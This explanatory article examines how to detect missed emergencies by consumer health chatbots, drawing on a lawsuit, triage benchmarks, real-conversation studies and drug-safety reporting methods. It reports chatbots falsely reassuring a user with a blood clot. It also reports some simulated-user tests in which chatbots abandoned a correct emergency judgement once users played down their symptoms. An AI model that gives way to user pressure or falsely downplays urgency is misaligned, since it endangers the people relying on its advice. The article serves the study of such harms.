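# Detecting rare harms from consumer chatbots that give health guidance

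## Why do missed emergencies go unseen when people ask a chatbot about symptoms?

A consumer health chatbot answers health questions from the public. Some companies sell one as a health product, but many people ask a general-purpose assistant such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. They ask about things like insurance bills, lab results and chest pain, and a few of them need an ambulance.

Triage means deciding how urgently a person needs care and where they should get it. Nurses do this when patients arrive at a hospital, and a chatbot in effect does it whenever someone asks whether a symptom can wait until Monday. Under-triage means advising less urgent care than the case needs, and over-triage means advising more. Ashwin Ramaswamy, a physician at Mount Sinai in New York who has tested ChatGPT's triage, told Fox News that under-triage can threaten lives, while over-triage can overwhelm emergency departments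 and delay care for people who need it. A missed emergency is a conversation in which the user described an emergency and the chatbot did not direct them to emergency care.

Most of the terms that drug and medical device regulators use for harms that appear after a product's release also apply to chatbots. An adverse event is harm that follows use of a product, whether or not the product caused it. A signal is a pattern in safety data that suggests a possible harm without proving it, and that warrants investigation. Ten similar reports of users who were reassured by a chatbot but turned out to have blood clots might be a signal. To judge whether ten is a lot, an investigator needs the denominator, which is the number of users or conversations at risk. Post-deployment surveillance is the systematic collection and analysis of these data after release.

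### How many people are asking

OpenAI's own count of users is the usual starting point for the denominator of a harm rate. In January, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) reported that over 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellness. By July 23, OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) put the figure at more than 300 million. The number of users grew by roughly 30 percent in under seven months, so if harms also rose by 30 percent, the risk to each user would not have changed.

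Suppose, as an illustration rather than an estimate, that each week one in every million of these users is harmed by the chatbot's advice. That would be about 300 people a week, or more than 15,000 a year, which would be a serious public health problem. Yet it would be nearly invisible from any one place. A doctor with a thousand patients, all of whom used the chatbot every week, would expect to see one case in about nineteen years. Staff at OpenAI would have to find 300 people's conversations among all those about healthcare, which accounts for more than 5 percent of ChatGPT's billions of weekly messages, according to OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026).

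The 300 million also includes people who wanted low-salt recipes. A better denominator for missed emergencies is the number of people who described an emergency, which neither of OpenAI's weekly totals provides.

Even rough figures for how many people use these chatbots have been misreported. OpenAI reported that more than 40 million people a day bring healthcare questions to ChatGPT as a whole. Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026) published that number on January 5, two days before OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health, a separate space in the app where users could connect their medical records. ChatGPT Health opened by waitlist to what OpenAI called "a small group of early users". But Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), the press release for a test in which ChatGPT Health under-triaged more than half of the emergencies, gave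 40 million as the new product's number of daily users. Fox News repeated the figure, and Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies* described the 40 million as US adults.

Using the wrong denominator can make harm look much rarer than it is. If ten people in a trial group of 100,000 users came to harm, the true rate would be one in 10,000. Dividing the same ten by 40 million gives a rate of one in four million, which makes the chatbot look 400 times safer.

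OpenAI found that people with access to its separate health space had more than 70 percent of their health conversations outside it. A safety team that monitored only that space would have missed most of these users' health questions.

### From symptom to report

Someone has a symptom, asks a chatbot about it, gets advice, decides what to do and then gets better or worse. For a harm to become known, somebody must then connect the outcome with the advice and tell someone else. Different people hold the information about each step. A lawsuit from July 2026 describes every step in unusual detail because the user survived and his lawyers have his chats.

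Scott Winters, a former pastor who lives in Florida, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a San Francisco court. He alleges that ChatGPT discouraged him from seeking care in the weeks before a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that lodges in the lungs, nearly killed him in July 2025. The details below come from the *Complaint* (2026) by Tech Justice Law, a nonprofit that represents him, and give only his side. Winters seeks damages and a court order making OpenAI pause its consumer health products until independent auditors find them safe. OpenAI began rolling out Health in ChatGPT to US users the day after he filed, as SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI launches Health in ChatGPT a day after lawsuit seeks to block* (2026) reported.

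OpenAI disputes the claims. Spokesperson Drew Pusateri told reporters that ChatGPT "is not a doctor" and is no substitute for medical care, and that treating a chatbot as the only explanation for someone's medical decisions is an oversimplification. He added that newer models are better at recognising when a user should see a professional (Quartz, 2026).

Winters felt suddenly dizzy at home on June 4, 2025. Four days later a worse spell forced him to break off a sermon. Church staff called paramedics, who examined him and told him that his condition appeared stable. At the symptom stage, the information is in the patient's body, and only the patient and whoever examines him have any of it. His hospital doctors later thought that small clots might already have been causing the dizziness, but nobody knew that in June, including the professionals who had seen him in person.

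Once Winters described his symptoms to ChatGPT, OpenAI had a record of them. But a log contains only what the user thinks to send. On June 10, too dizzy to stand, he lay on the floor, photographed the distance to his recliner and asked for steps to get back to it safely. Anyone searching the logs for people who ask "is this an emergency?" would miss that request.

ChatGPT gave him instructions for scooting across the floor. Tech Justice Law alleges that over that month ChatGPT attributed his dizziness to dysautonomia (a disorder of the nerves that regulate functions such as heart rate and blood pressure), endorsed his staying in the recliner, and indicated that he would need eight to ten more episodes before the condition counted as serious. Hours before the embolism, he mentioned tenderness in his groin, and ChatGPT replied that this was "not something dangerous".

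OpenAI stored all of the conversations, and according to the lawyers, its systems never blocked or ended one. But the failure would have been harder to spot at the time than it seems now. Some of the replies mentioned a neurologist or "a skilled provider", so a filter for answers that never mention a doctor would have missed them. The alleged harm also built up over weeks of reassurance. A reviewer who read a single exchange from early June would have seen a dizzy man whom paramedics had just called stable, and might reasonably have not flagged it.

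Developers mostly can't see what people do with a chatbot's advice. The log looks the same whether a user closes the app to call an ambulance or to go to bed, because the messages stop either way. Often no clinician is available to give a second opinion either, since OpenAI found that seven in ten health conversations happen outside normal clinic hours. Winters, unusually, kept typing. In June he wrote that people in his church thought he was crazy for not going to the hospital. Those people and his wife, a registered nurse, could see that he was staying at home. It is less clear how much they knew of the advice behind that decision, because he also wrote that he had not managed to explain his condition to his wife.

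On July 13 Winters called 911 with chest pain and shortness of breath, and hospital staff found massive clots in both lungs. They now knew the outcome and part of the history, because Winters told his doctors that he had relied on ChatGPT. In the medical record, one doctor rejected the dysautonomia diagnosis with the remark "self-diagnosed from the internet", while the occupational therapists named ChatGPT. A researcher who searched hospital records for "ChatGPT" would find the therapists' note but miss the doctor's.

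OpenAI had some evidence of the outcome. The complaint includes chats from July 14, the day after the embolism, in which Winters discussed avoiding the rehabilitation programme that his doctors recommended. The same account therefore contained the original advice and, later, a strong hint that he had been hospitalised, but someone would have had to look for both to connect them.

The doctors' explanation doesn't establish what effect the advice had. They concluded that the embolism came from lack of movement, which would make the advice to stay in the recliner part of the cause. They also thought that smaller clots might have caused the earlier dizziness. If so, Winters was ill before he received most of the advice, and the harm came from delayed care. Winters also says that the dizziness made it hard to leave the chair. OpenAI's objection about the whole story therefore has some merit. The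 embolism counts as an adverse event whatever caused it, but Winters would have to prove that ChatGPT caused it.

Winters's case became public a year after his embolism, through a lawsuit. By then OpenAI had retired GPT-4o, the model he used, as MobileSyrup reported in *Man sues OpenAI, says ChatGPT medical advice nearly killed him*, so whatever the case revealed came too late to protect that model's other users. No routine reporting channel would have made the case public sooner. Many countries require reports of harmful incidents with medicines and devices, but the computer scientist Ehud Reiter, in *Real-world safety and harms from patient-facing LLMs*, found no comparable requirement for chatbots. Volunteers run databases of harmful chatbot incidents, but most people have never heard of them.

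The New York Times reported, according to Quartz, that this appears to be the first suit to allege that a chatbot's health advice directly harmed someone who came to it with medical questions. Yet at the rate of one in a million used above, there would be more than 15,000 harms a year. The true rate may be far lower, or almost nobody who is harmed may report it, let alone sue. We can't tell which from the number of lawsuits.

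### Why an omission leaves so little trace

When a chatbot misses an emergency, the harm is hours or weeks of lost treatment for a condition that was already under way, such as a heart attack or a clot. Seeing this harm requires comparing what happened with what would have happened if the person had gone to hospital earlier. A drug reaction is easier to notice because it is often something new, like a rash three days after the first tablet. The patient also has a box with the drug's name on it and a prescriber who may ask about side effects.

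People rarely ask whether a chatbot's advice delayed care, because the illness itself seems to explain the outcome. When someone dies of a heart attack, the heart attack seems explanation enough. Harmful delays are also hard to notice among the many emergencies that would happen anyway. If one person in a thousand has a pulmonary embolism in a given year, 300 million chatbot users would have nearly 6,000 a week even without chatbots, and a few dozen cases made worse by delay would look like bad luck.

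An obvious cause can hide a chatbot's role in a death, even when the chatbot gave active advice. The Star's *After deaths, lawsuits against AI companies test a new strategy* (2026) reports that one young man's mother at first blamed his death in May 2025 on the drugs he had taken. She learned only later, from his chats, that ChatGPT had given him detailed advice on using them.

The user may not suspect the advice either. Winters was still planning his recovery with ChatGPT the day after he nearly died. Someone who waits two days with a serious infection and then recovers may never learn that the delay mattered. Good advice is easier to notice. OpenAI tells of a woman in San Francisco whose mother, in Indonesia, suddenly lost vision. The family blamed fatigue, but ChatGPT warned of a possible stroke, a blood pressure reading supported the warning, and the mother went to hospital. The daughter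 knew what the chatbot had contributed because it had given a warning she could remember. Users who get no warning have no such moment to recall, so the stories that reach a company overrepresent its successes.

Reporting systems for medicines also miss most harms, but with chatbots the worst outcomes leave the person who saw the advice unable to report it. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI over her death, alleging that ChatGPT had designed a schedule for tapering off the medication that controlled her seizures. Relatives have to think of looking in the account, get into it, and recognise what they find. The chats may also be gone, since OpenAI lets users delete conversations from its systems within 30 days.

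Investigators can look for missed emergencies in three sources, but each is incomplete. Reports from users, relatives and clinicians can link a chatbot's advice to what happened afterwards, but only if someone suspects a connection. Chat logs record questions and answers on a vast scale but contain little about what users did next. Data on health outcomes, gathered by following up users or from medical records, show who came to harm but rarely record chatbot use.

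## How often do chatbots fail to send people to emergency care?

People looking for missed emergencies need a rough estimate of how often they occur. The most often quoted figure is 52 percent, the share of emergencies that ChatGPT Health under-triaged in the Mount Sinai test. That test used invented patients, and the figure is based on fewer of them than the news coverage suggested.

### The Mount Sinai test

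In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) wrote 30 scenarios covering 21 areas of medicine. Each scenario had two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as lab results, for a total of 60 cases. Three doctors used clinical guidelines to rate each case on a four-level urgency scale. They settled on a single correct level for half of the cases and accepted either of two neighbouring levels for the rest.

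The researchers then varied four details of every case: the patient's race, the patient's sex, whether somebody had offered an opinion about the symptoms, and whether an obstacle such as a lack of insurance stood in the way of care. Each detail had two options, which made 16 variants per case and 960 prompts in total. Over three days in January 2026, they entered each prompt into a new ChatGPT Health conversation. In the prompt, they told the chatbot to give a short explanation, a single letter from A to D and a confidence score, and to pick a letter even if it would normally ask a question first.

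These are the results for the 30 cases with one correct answer:

| Correct advice | Cases | Responses | Correct | Under-triaged | Over-triaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: monitor at home | 8 | 128 | 35.2% | n/a | 64.8% |
| B: see a doctor in the next few weeks | 8 | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| C: see a doctor within 24–48 hours | 10 | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| D: go to the emergency department now | 4 | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | n/a |

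The paper's abstract places the most dangerous failures among non-urgent cases and emergencies, and gives figures of 35 percent and 48 percent for them. These are the rates of correct answers, though they are easy to misread as failure rates. ChatGPT Health therefore over-triaged 64.8 percent of non-urgent cases, the figure that later papers cite. It sent none of those patients to an emergency department, and mostly told them to book an appointment.

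The 52 percent comes from only four cases, which cover two illnesses, each with and without test results. One patient is a 36-year-old with asthma who has wheezed for 12 hours despite using a rescue inhaler four times. The other is a 23-year-old with diabetic ketoacidosis, a complication of diabetes in which acid builds up in the blood. ChatGPT Health under-triaged the patient in 33 of 64 responses, 28 of them about asthma. Its explanations for the asthma answers mentioned that the patient's carbon dioxide was slightly high, an early sign of failing breathing, but treated the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring.

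The figure could have been very different with other illnesses. The researchers also tested four textbook emergencies: stroke, a severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health answered correctly all 128 times, according to the supplement to Ramaswamy and colleagues' paper. The under-triage rate is 17 percent for all six illnesses pooled and 16 percent for diabetic ketoacidosis alone. None of these is the real rate, because the researchers did not choose the six illnesses to match the emergencies that people bring to a chatbot.

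A reviewer for the journal raised the same problem in the published peer review file. The 16 variants mostly left the answers unchanged, so the model, the reviewer wrote, "isn't truly being stress tested 960 times". Asking about the same asthma attack 32 times gives a good estimate of how ChatGPT Health handles that attack, but little information about how it handles a blood clot.

The abstract also reports an odds ratio of 11.7 for a shift in the recommendation when friends or family minimised the symptoms, but the shift was statistically significant only in the cases where the doctors accepted two levels. In those cases, an outside opinion raised the share of responses with a changed recommendation from 3.3 to 13.3 percent. The odds ratio is larger than this fourfold rise because it comes from a statistical model that accounts for differences between cases. Some of the opinions were false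 alarms, only 21 of the 40 shifts went towards less urgent care, and nearly all the shifts that followed an opinion stayed within the range the doctors accepted. In the clear-cut urgent and emergency cases, ChatGPT Health under-triaged slightly less often when the prompt included an opinion, but chance could explain the difference.

Ramaswamy and colleagues think their most consequential finding may instead concern a banner ChatGPT Health can show that links to a suicide crisis line. In prompts about a 27-year-old who had thought about taking a lot of pills, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when the prompt gave only symptoms and history, but in none of the 16 when it also included normal test results.

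### Does the answer format explain the failures?

OpenAI replied that the test did not reflect how people use the product. Its spokesperson said the company had built ChatGPT Health for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, according to Medical Economics' *ChatGPT Health missed half of medical emergencies in first independent safety test* (2026). The spokesperson added that OpenAI was still working on safety before a wider release. OpenAI also complained about an outdated model, but in Riddle's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026), that complaint seems to concern an Oxford study that used a model from 2024.

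Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested the objection about format. They gave the same 60 cases to six newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but not to ChatGPT Health, which was unavailable where they work. On the four emergency cases, the models under-triaged 17 percent of the time with the original prompt. The rate rose to 50 percent when the researchers rewrote the cases in a patient's words and let the models answer freely. It fell to 21 percent when they kept the rewritten message but required a single-letter answer.

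This counts against the simplest form of the objection, that forcing models to pick a letter causes the failures. Fraile Navarro and colleagues had argued something close to that in an earlier version of the paper, after a smaller experiment in which three models failed an asthma case when they had to pick a letter but passed it when they could write freely. They withdrew the general claim when the fuller test suggested the opposite.

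However, the free-form answers were less alarming than their score suggests. For the diabetic patient without test results, the models advised checking glucose and ketones immediately, being seen that day, and going to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't take them. Two AI judges then rated this advice on a scale with no option between "now" and "within 24–48 hours", and they often chose "within 24–48 hours".

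Whether an answer like that is a missed emergency depends on the user. Someone with a ketone meter would learn within minutes to go to hospital, while someone who skims the answer and remembers "be seen today" might book an afternoon appointment. A company that searches its logs for missed emergencies will find many such answers and have to decide how to count them. In this test, 60 percent of the free answers made the more urgent step conditional on information the model didn't have.

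Experts also disagree about what counts as an emergency. Ramaswamy told NBC News that anyone with medical training would send the asthma patient to the emergency room, but the doctor who audited Fraile Navarro and colleagues' results did not agree. The original label has better support, since three doctors working from guidelines backed it and only one doctor disagreed. But if that label is wrong, most of the 52 percent would no longer count as failures.

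### Other tests and newer models

Doctors were finding chatbots' answers unsafe before ChatGPT Health existed. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites one example, in which Draelos and colleagues asked public chatbots the kind of medical questions that patients ask and got some problematic or unsafe replies. Later tests have used more cases and newer models.

*CARE-BENCH* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) contains 500 cases reconstructed from existing medical dialogues and patient questions. Each case reveals the patient's information in up to three steps. The right response at each step is to ask for more information, suggest self-care, recommend an ordinary appointment or recommend urgent care, which includes same-day appointments as well as emergency care. Urgent care was the right response at 51 of the 269 steps held back for testing.

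Without special instructions, GPT-5.5 failed to recommend urgent care in 8 of the 51, and Claude Opus 4.7 in 10. GPT-5.4 Mini and Gemini Flash Lite missed three each, while HuatuoGPT-o1, a model specialised for medicine, missed 44. The two models with the fewest misses also raised the most false alarms, recommending urgent care in 27 and 20 percent of the steps that didn't call for it. A chatbot that sent everyone to hospital would have a miss rate of zero but would cause problems of its own, so a miss rate is hard to interpret without the false alarm rate.

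A more common failure was giving advice too soon. When the 11 models should have asked the patient for more information, they did so only 19 percent of the time. That rose to 34 percent when a short instruction told them to be brief, safe and action-oriented. This weakens OpenAI's defence, because a conversation improves on a single prompt only if the chatbot asks the right question or the user volunteers the answer.

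CARE-Bench has several weaknesses. GPT-5.5 helped write the cases and classified every model's replies, including its own. The human reviewers were a doctoral student in public health and a medical trainee. A limit of roughly 225 words may have cut off some models' replies before they reached their advice.

For breathing problems, *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports under-triage in 4 of 50 high-risk responses from ChatGPT-5.5, 8 of 50 from Gemini 3.5 Flash and 11 of 50 from Grok 4.1. Most rates for mainstream models in these newer tests are well below 52 percent. That doesn't show that ChatGPT Health has improved, because the cases differ and none of the newer tests included it. Mount Sinai said its researchers planned to test updated versions.

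*ELICITED* (Zhu, Shi and Zhou, 2026) cites a study of more than five million emergency department visits that classified 3.3 percent of them as under-triaged by hospital staff. This figure isn't directly comparable with ChatGPT Health's 52 percent, because it is a share of all visits, while the 52 percent is a share of emergencies. Across all 480 responses with one correct answer, ChatGPT Health under-triaged 9 percent. Comparing that with 3.3 percent still isn't fair, because the researchers who tested ChatGPT Health chose the mix of cases, and because hospital staff can look at the patient and take a pulse.

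### When a person does the asking

Most of these tests give the chatbot a tidy description of the patient. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an ordinary person has to provide that description. They recruited 1,298 people in the UK and assigned them scenarios from a set of ten, each describing someone at home with symptoms. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose a course of action, from self-care to an ambulance. Three groups used chatbots running on GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ respectively. A control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website.

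When researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, they named a relevant condition 95 percent of the time and chose the right action 56 percent of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 35 percent of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 45 percent. They did no better than the control group at choosing the right action and worse at naming relevant conditions.

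In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important details. Two users described symptoms of the same kind of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, but the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Bean told Riddle that only the first user had written of "the worst headache I've ever had." The models mentioned a relevant condition in about two thirds of conversations or more, but users often left it out of their final answer.

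A user can therefore make the wrong decision even when the model knows the right one, so testing a model's knowledge can't replace testing users' decisions. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may get more information from users. The participants also weren't ill, and someone in real pain might describe it more fully than someone reading from a card, or might be too frightened to describe it well.

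Simulated patients don't solve this problem. When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with an AI model playing the patient, the simulated patients chose the right action 57 percent of the time, and their results only weakly predicted how real people did on the same scenarios.

Simulations can still reveal failures that a single prompt would miss. In *SIM-UT*, Mittal, Mundhra and colleagues (2026) tested three WhatsApp health chatbots with simulated users. Staff of UserTrace, the company behind the simulation method, led the project. The chatbots recognised emergencies at first, but some backed down when the user played down the symptoms without adding any new facts. One agreed that a mother could wait until morning to get care for a child whose ear infection had led to a bad headache and sensitivity to light, which can be signs of meningitis. Longer conversations give a chatbot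 more opportunities to recognise an emergency, but they also let users talk it out of that judgement.

### What real conversations show

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, studied real conversations instead of invented patients. They paid 1,252 ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan through a crowdsourcing platform to donate their chat histories. A script on each participant's computer removed names, email addresses and similar details before upload. The researchers grouped the 202,590 conversations by topic, used an AI classifier to label what users wanted from the health-related ones, and ended up with 15,555 health conversations from 754 people.

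A second AI model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then judged the safety of ChatGPT's replies. For each reply, it was given up to five preceding exchanges as context. It rated the likelihood and severity of harm and the adequacy of any safeguards, then gave an overall score from 1 (most dangerous) to 7. Each conversation received the score of its worst reply, so longer conversations had more opportunities to score badly. The researchers called a conversation "high-risk" if it scored 3 ("somewhat unsafe") or below.

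By that definition, between 21 and 26 percent of health conversations in each country were high-risk, although the typical conversation scored 6. Among questions about symptoms, the share was 33 to 40 percent. One author read 128 high-risk conversations and found that in 56 of them ChatGPT hadn't referred the user to a professional or had played down how serious or urgent the problem was. Some of those 56 may be missed emergencies, but many are probably milder failures, such as an answer about a chronic condition that should have mentioned a doctor. The study doesn't report how many were emergencies.

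In a second round, the researchers also gave the judge a summary of what each user had revealed in earlier conversations, such as an ulcer or past surgery. About a quarter of the conversations it had rated low-risk then became high-risk. Neither the conversations nor the summaries showed whether a user with chest pain had a heart attack or heartburn, whether a doctor had already examined them, or what they did after reading the reply. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella therefore treat the scores as measures of risk rather than harm. They also warn that paid crowdworkers, many of them young men, don't represent their countries.

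Their data give little reason to expect new models to fix the problem by themselves. The high-risk share rose with each main version from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1 in all four countries, and fell with GPT-5.2 only in India and Nigeria. The trend held after the researchers adjusted for the type of question, but it might still reflect changes in what people asked, since users may have trusted later models with harder problems.

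### Why an error rate is not a harm rate

The Mount Sinai test and CARE-Bench measure how often a chatbot gives wrong answers under test conditions. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella estimate how often it gives unsafe answers in real use. People often mistake either figure for the rate at which users come to harm, which none of these studies measures.

To estimate how often a chatbot misses emergencies in real use, we would need to know which emergencies people bring to it and how they describe them. In testing, ChatGPT Health missed none of the textbook emergencies but 52 percent of those involving the other two illnesses. If nine in ten real emergencies resembled the textbook ones, it would miss about 5 percent of them. If only one in ten did, it would miss about 46 percent. The descriptions matter because real users leave out details that the test prompts supply.

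Going from real use to harm takes more information. For emergencies, the calculation looks like this:

**Harms per health conversation = share of conversations about a real emergency × share of those that the chatbot misses × share of those users who delay care because of the answer × share of those delays that do damage**

The tests allow a guess at the second number, but estimating the first requires knowing how many users are truly ill. Nearly one in five health conversations with Microsoft's Copilot concerned personal symptoms or conditions, according to a study that Hua and colleagues cite, but most symptoms aren't emergencies.

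The third number depends on how many people follow the advice and what they would have done without it. Some will go to hospital anyway because the pain gets worse or a relative insists, and others would have stayed at home whatever the chatbot told them. The control group in Bean and colleagues' experiment also tended to underestimate how serious the scenarios were, so some delays that follow bad advice would have happened without a chatbot.

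Suppose a chatbot misses 20 percent of real emergencies, and one in ten of the resulting delays does lasting damage. If one health conversation in 100 is about a real emergency, and half of the users with a missed emergency delay care because of the answer, a million conversations lead to 100 harms. If instead one conversation in 10,000 is about a real emergency, and one in ten of the users with a missed emergency delays care because of the answer, a million conversations lead to 0.2 harms. The harm differs by a factor of 500 even though the chatbot's error rate is the same.

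## What can reports of harm reveal, and how should they be collected?

A spontaneous report is an account of harm that a user, relative or clinician sends in unprompted. Drug regulators have relied on such reports for decades to find side effects that trials missed. The reports start from a harm, whereas researchers who test a chatbot's answers have to guess how many people those answers hurt.

In a well-known case report published in *Annals of Internal Medicine: Clinical Cases* in 2025, Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk described a 60-year-old man who arrived at an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. He had poisoned himself by replacing table salt with sodium bromide for three months, after consulting ChatGPT about removing chloride from his diet. Bromide in large amounts can cause paranoia and hallucinations. Neither a triage test nor a search of chat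 logs would have found this harm, because nobody would have thought to write the scenario or search for "bromide".

But the doctors never saw the man's conversation. They could only infer from the dates that he had used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. When they asked GPT-3.5 what could replace chloride, the answer included bromide without a specific health warning, which makes his story plausible. Their test doesn't show what he asked, or whether he got a warning and ignored it.

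### How reporting works for drugs and devices

In the US, anyone can report a suspected side effect to the manufacturer or to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), whose MedWatch programme takes reports by web form, post, fax or phone. Doctors and patients report voluntarily, but manufacturers must forward the reports they receive, as Suranjan De of the FDA explained in *Reporting and Public Viewing of Individual Case Safety Reports (ICSRs)*. The FDA used to process about 6 million reports a year in seven databases. In March 2026 it began to merge these databases into one, the Adverse Event Monitoring System, and planned to add the device database in May.

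The UK's Yellow Card scheme takes reports about medicines and medical devices from professionals and the public. In its guidance, *The Yellow Card scheme*, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency tells people they can report a suspected side effect without proving that the medicine caused it. Both countries' schemes are for regulated products, so they cover a general-purpose chatbot only if it counts as a medical device.

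A report also has to meet a minimum standard. The international one for medicines is EMA's *ICH E2D(R1) Guideline on post-approval safety data* (2025), which the European Medicines Agency put into effect in March 2026. It requires four things:

- an adverse event or another reportable problem, such as a medication error
- a suspected product
- an identifiable patient
- an identifiable reporter

Even an age or sex is enough to make a patient "identifiable", because the purpose is to establish that a real person exists. An online username alone is not enough, and neither is a claim that "twenty patients" had a reaction. If the person reporting has no first-hand knowledge, the company should try to reach someone who does.

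Drug companies have 15 days to send a case to the regulator if it is both serious and unexpected. Serious cases include deaths, threats to life, hospital admissions and lasting disability. Companies should also regularly check the websites and apps they run for mentions of side effects. This would be demanding for a chatbot developer, because so many people describe their health in its chat logs. Scott Winters, for example, was discussing his rehabilitation with ChatGPT the day after his embolism, and a rule like this might have required OpenAI to notice his case.

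Staff then code each event with terms from a standard medical dictionary that the FDA uses for its drug database. Without shared codes, one person's "waited too long" and another's "late diagnosis" would be counted separately.

The same case is often reported several times, for example by a patient, two doctors and a manufacturer. EMA's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module VI Addendum I* (2017) describes how to find these duplicates. Software groups reports by country, sex and age, then scores how closely they match on details such as the drug and the reaction. A person must confirm each match before staff merge the duplicates into a single master case that keeps all the old case numbers.

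Duplicate reports matter most when there are few reports. Researchers who studied quinine and low platelet counts found that 20 percent of 141 reports in the FDA's database were duplicates. Some detection methods can flag a pattern from only three reports, so one or two copies could create a false alarm. A chatbot database could easily receive five reports of Winters's embolism, from him, his wife, a hospital therapist, his lawyers and a stranger who read about the lawsuit.

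### How a cluster of reports becomes a signal

Spontaneous reports don't show how many people used a product, so analysts compare reports with other reports, a method called disproportionality analysis. As *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* explains, analysts look for combinations of a product and an event that are reported more often than expected from the rest of the database.

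The simplest measure is the proportional reporting ratio. It is the share of one product's reports that mention an event, divided by the share of all other products' reports that mention it. Here is an invented example:

| | Delayed emergency care | Other problems | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | 20 | 380 | 400 |
| All other chatbots | 50 | 3,950 | 4,000 |

Delayed emergency care makes up 5 percent of the reports on chatbot A (20 ÷ 400) and 1.25 percent of those on the other chatbots (50 ÷ 4,000), a ratio of 4. The 95 percent confidence interval for this ratio runs from about 2.4 to 6.6, so chance alone is a poor explanation for the difference. The reporting odds ratio, a related measure, is 4.2 (20/380 divided by 50/3,950).

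A ratio of 4 is a reason to read chatbot A's 20 reports of delayed care, but it doesn't show that chatbot A is four times as dangerous. Suppose chatbot A has 100 million users and the other chatbots together also have 100 million. Chatbot A's users then sent in fewer reports of delayed care than the others' users did, 20 against 50. The ratio is high because the difference was proportionally larger for reports of other problems. Perhaps chatbot A handles emergencies badly, or perhaps its users don't bother to report minor problems.

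Publicity can change the ratio even if the chatbot stays the same. Suppose a newspaper runs a story about chatbot A and a missed blood clot, and 40 of its users who had kept quiet now report delayed care. Chatbot A then has 60 such reports out of 440, and the ratio rises from 4 to nearly 11. All 40 new reports may be true. If the story also prompts 100 reports of delayed care from users of other chatbots, the ratio is 3.7, lower than before the story.

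Something similar seems to have happened with semaglutide, the diabetes and weight-loss drug. European regulators opened a safety review in July 2023. Melamed, Parsi‐Zahabi and colleagues (2026), in *Semaglutide and Panic Attacks*, found that reports of panic attacks rose from 6.7 per 10,000 semaglutide reports in 2018–2022 to 42.0 in 2023–2024. The reporting odds ratio compared with dulaglutide, a similar drug, was 5.08 for the whole period but 2.24 before the review. Adjusting for age, sex and the reason for taking the drug reduced the pre-review ratio to 1.38, which chance could explain. Randomised trials and studies that followed patients showed no consistent increase in panic attacks or anxiety.

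Not every warning has this effect. *Existence of Notoriety Bias in FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS) Database* compared 31 drugs before and after FDA alerts or label changes, and the proportional reporting ratio rose for 14 of them and fell for 17. Many of those alerts probably got little attention outside medicine. News about ChatGPT is more like news about semaglutide, since millions of people use both and journalists often cover them. Analysts of chatbot reports should therefore follow Melamed and colleagues by choosing a comparison product that people use for similar reasons and calculating the ratio separately for reports that arrived before the news.

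### How many harms go unreported

The standard estimate of how many adverse drug reactions go unreported comes from *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006), which reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries. Each study had searched intensively for drug reactions. The median share that had never reached a reporting system was 94 percent.

The studies' estimates vary too much to recover the true number of cases by multiplying reports by 17. In the middle half of the studies, 82 to 98 percent of cases went unreported, so ten reports could represent from about 56 to 500 cases.

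People often fail to report even the worst drug reactions. In general practice, a median of 80 percent of the more serious reactions went unreported, compared with 95 percent of all reactions. In hospitals, the median was 95 percent even for serious reactions. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, in which the skin comes away in sheets. Only 4 percent of 674 episodes were reported to the national programme. The review also cites a single Australian centre where 71.6 percent of 81 patients with severe skin reactions had a report, so reporting rates evidently depend heavily on local habits.

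Harms from chatbots will probably be reported less often than harms from drugs, at least for now. A doctor who suspects a drug reaction can check the patient's medication list, but hospital admission forms have no field for chatbot use. Patients may be embarrassed to admit that they trusted a chatbot over a worried spouse. When a chatbot misses an emergency, the resulting harm is also easy to mistake for the normal course of the illness. Developers have no general duty to forward the reports they receive.

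A chatbot developer has an exact copy of the advice and can put a report form on the same screen, whereas a drug company doesn't know whether a patient swallowed the tablet. With a good form, chatbot reports might eventually be better than drug reports at recording what the product did. Nobody can yet say what share of missed emergencies goes unreported, because that requires an independent count of them, like the counts in the studies Hazell and Shakir reviewed.

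### What exists for chatbots

Two public databases, the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, draw on news stories to collect incidents involving any kind of AI. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that such sources favour sudden, dramatic events reported in English. The news is more likely to cover a teenager's suicide than a man who waited two days with appendicitis and recovered.

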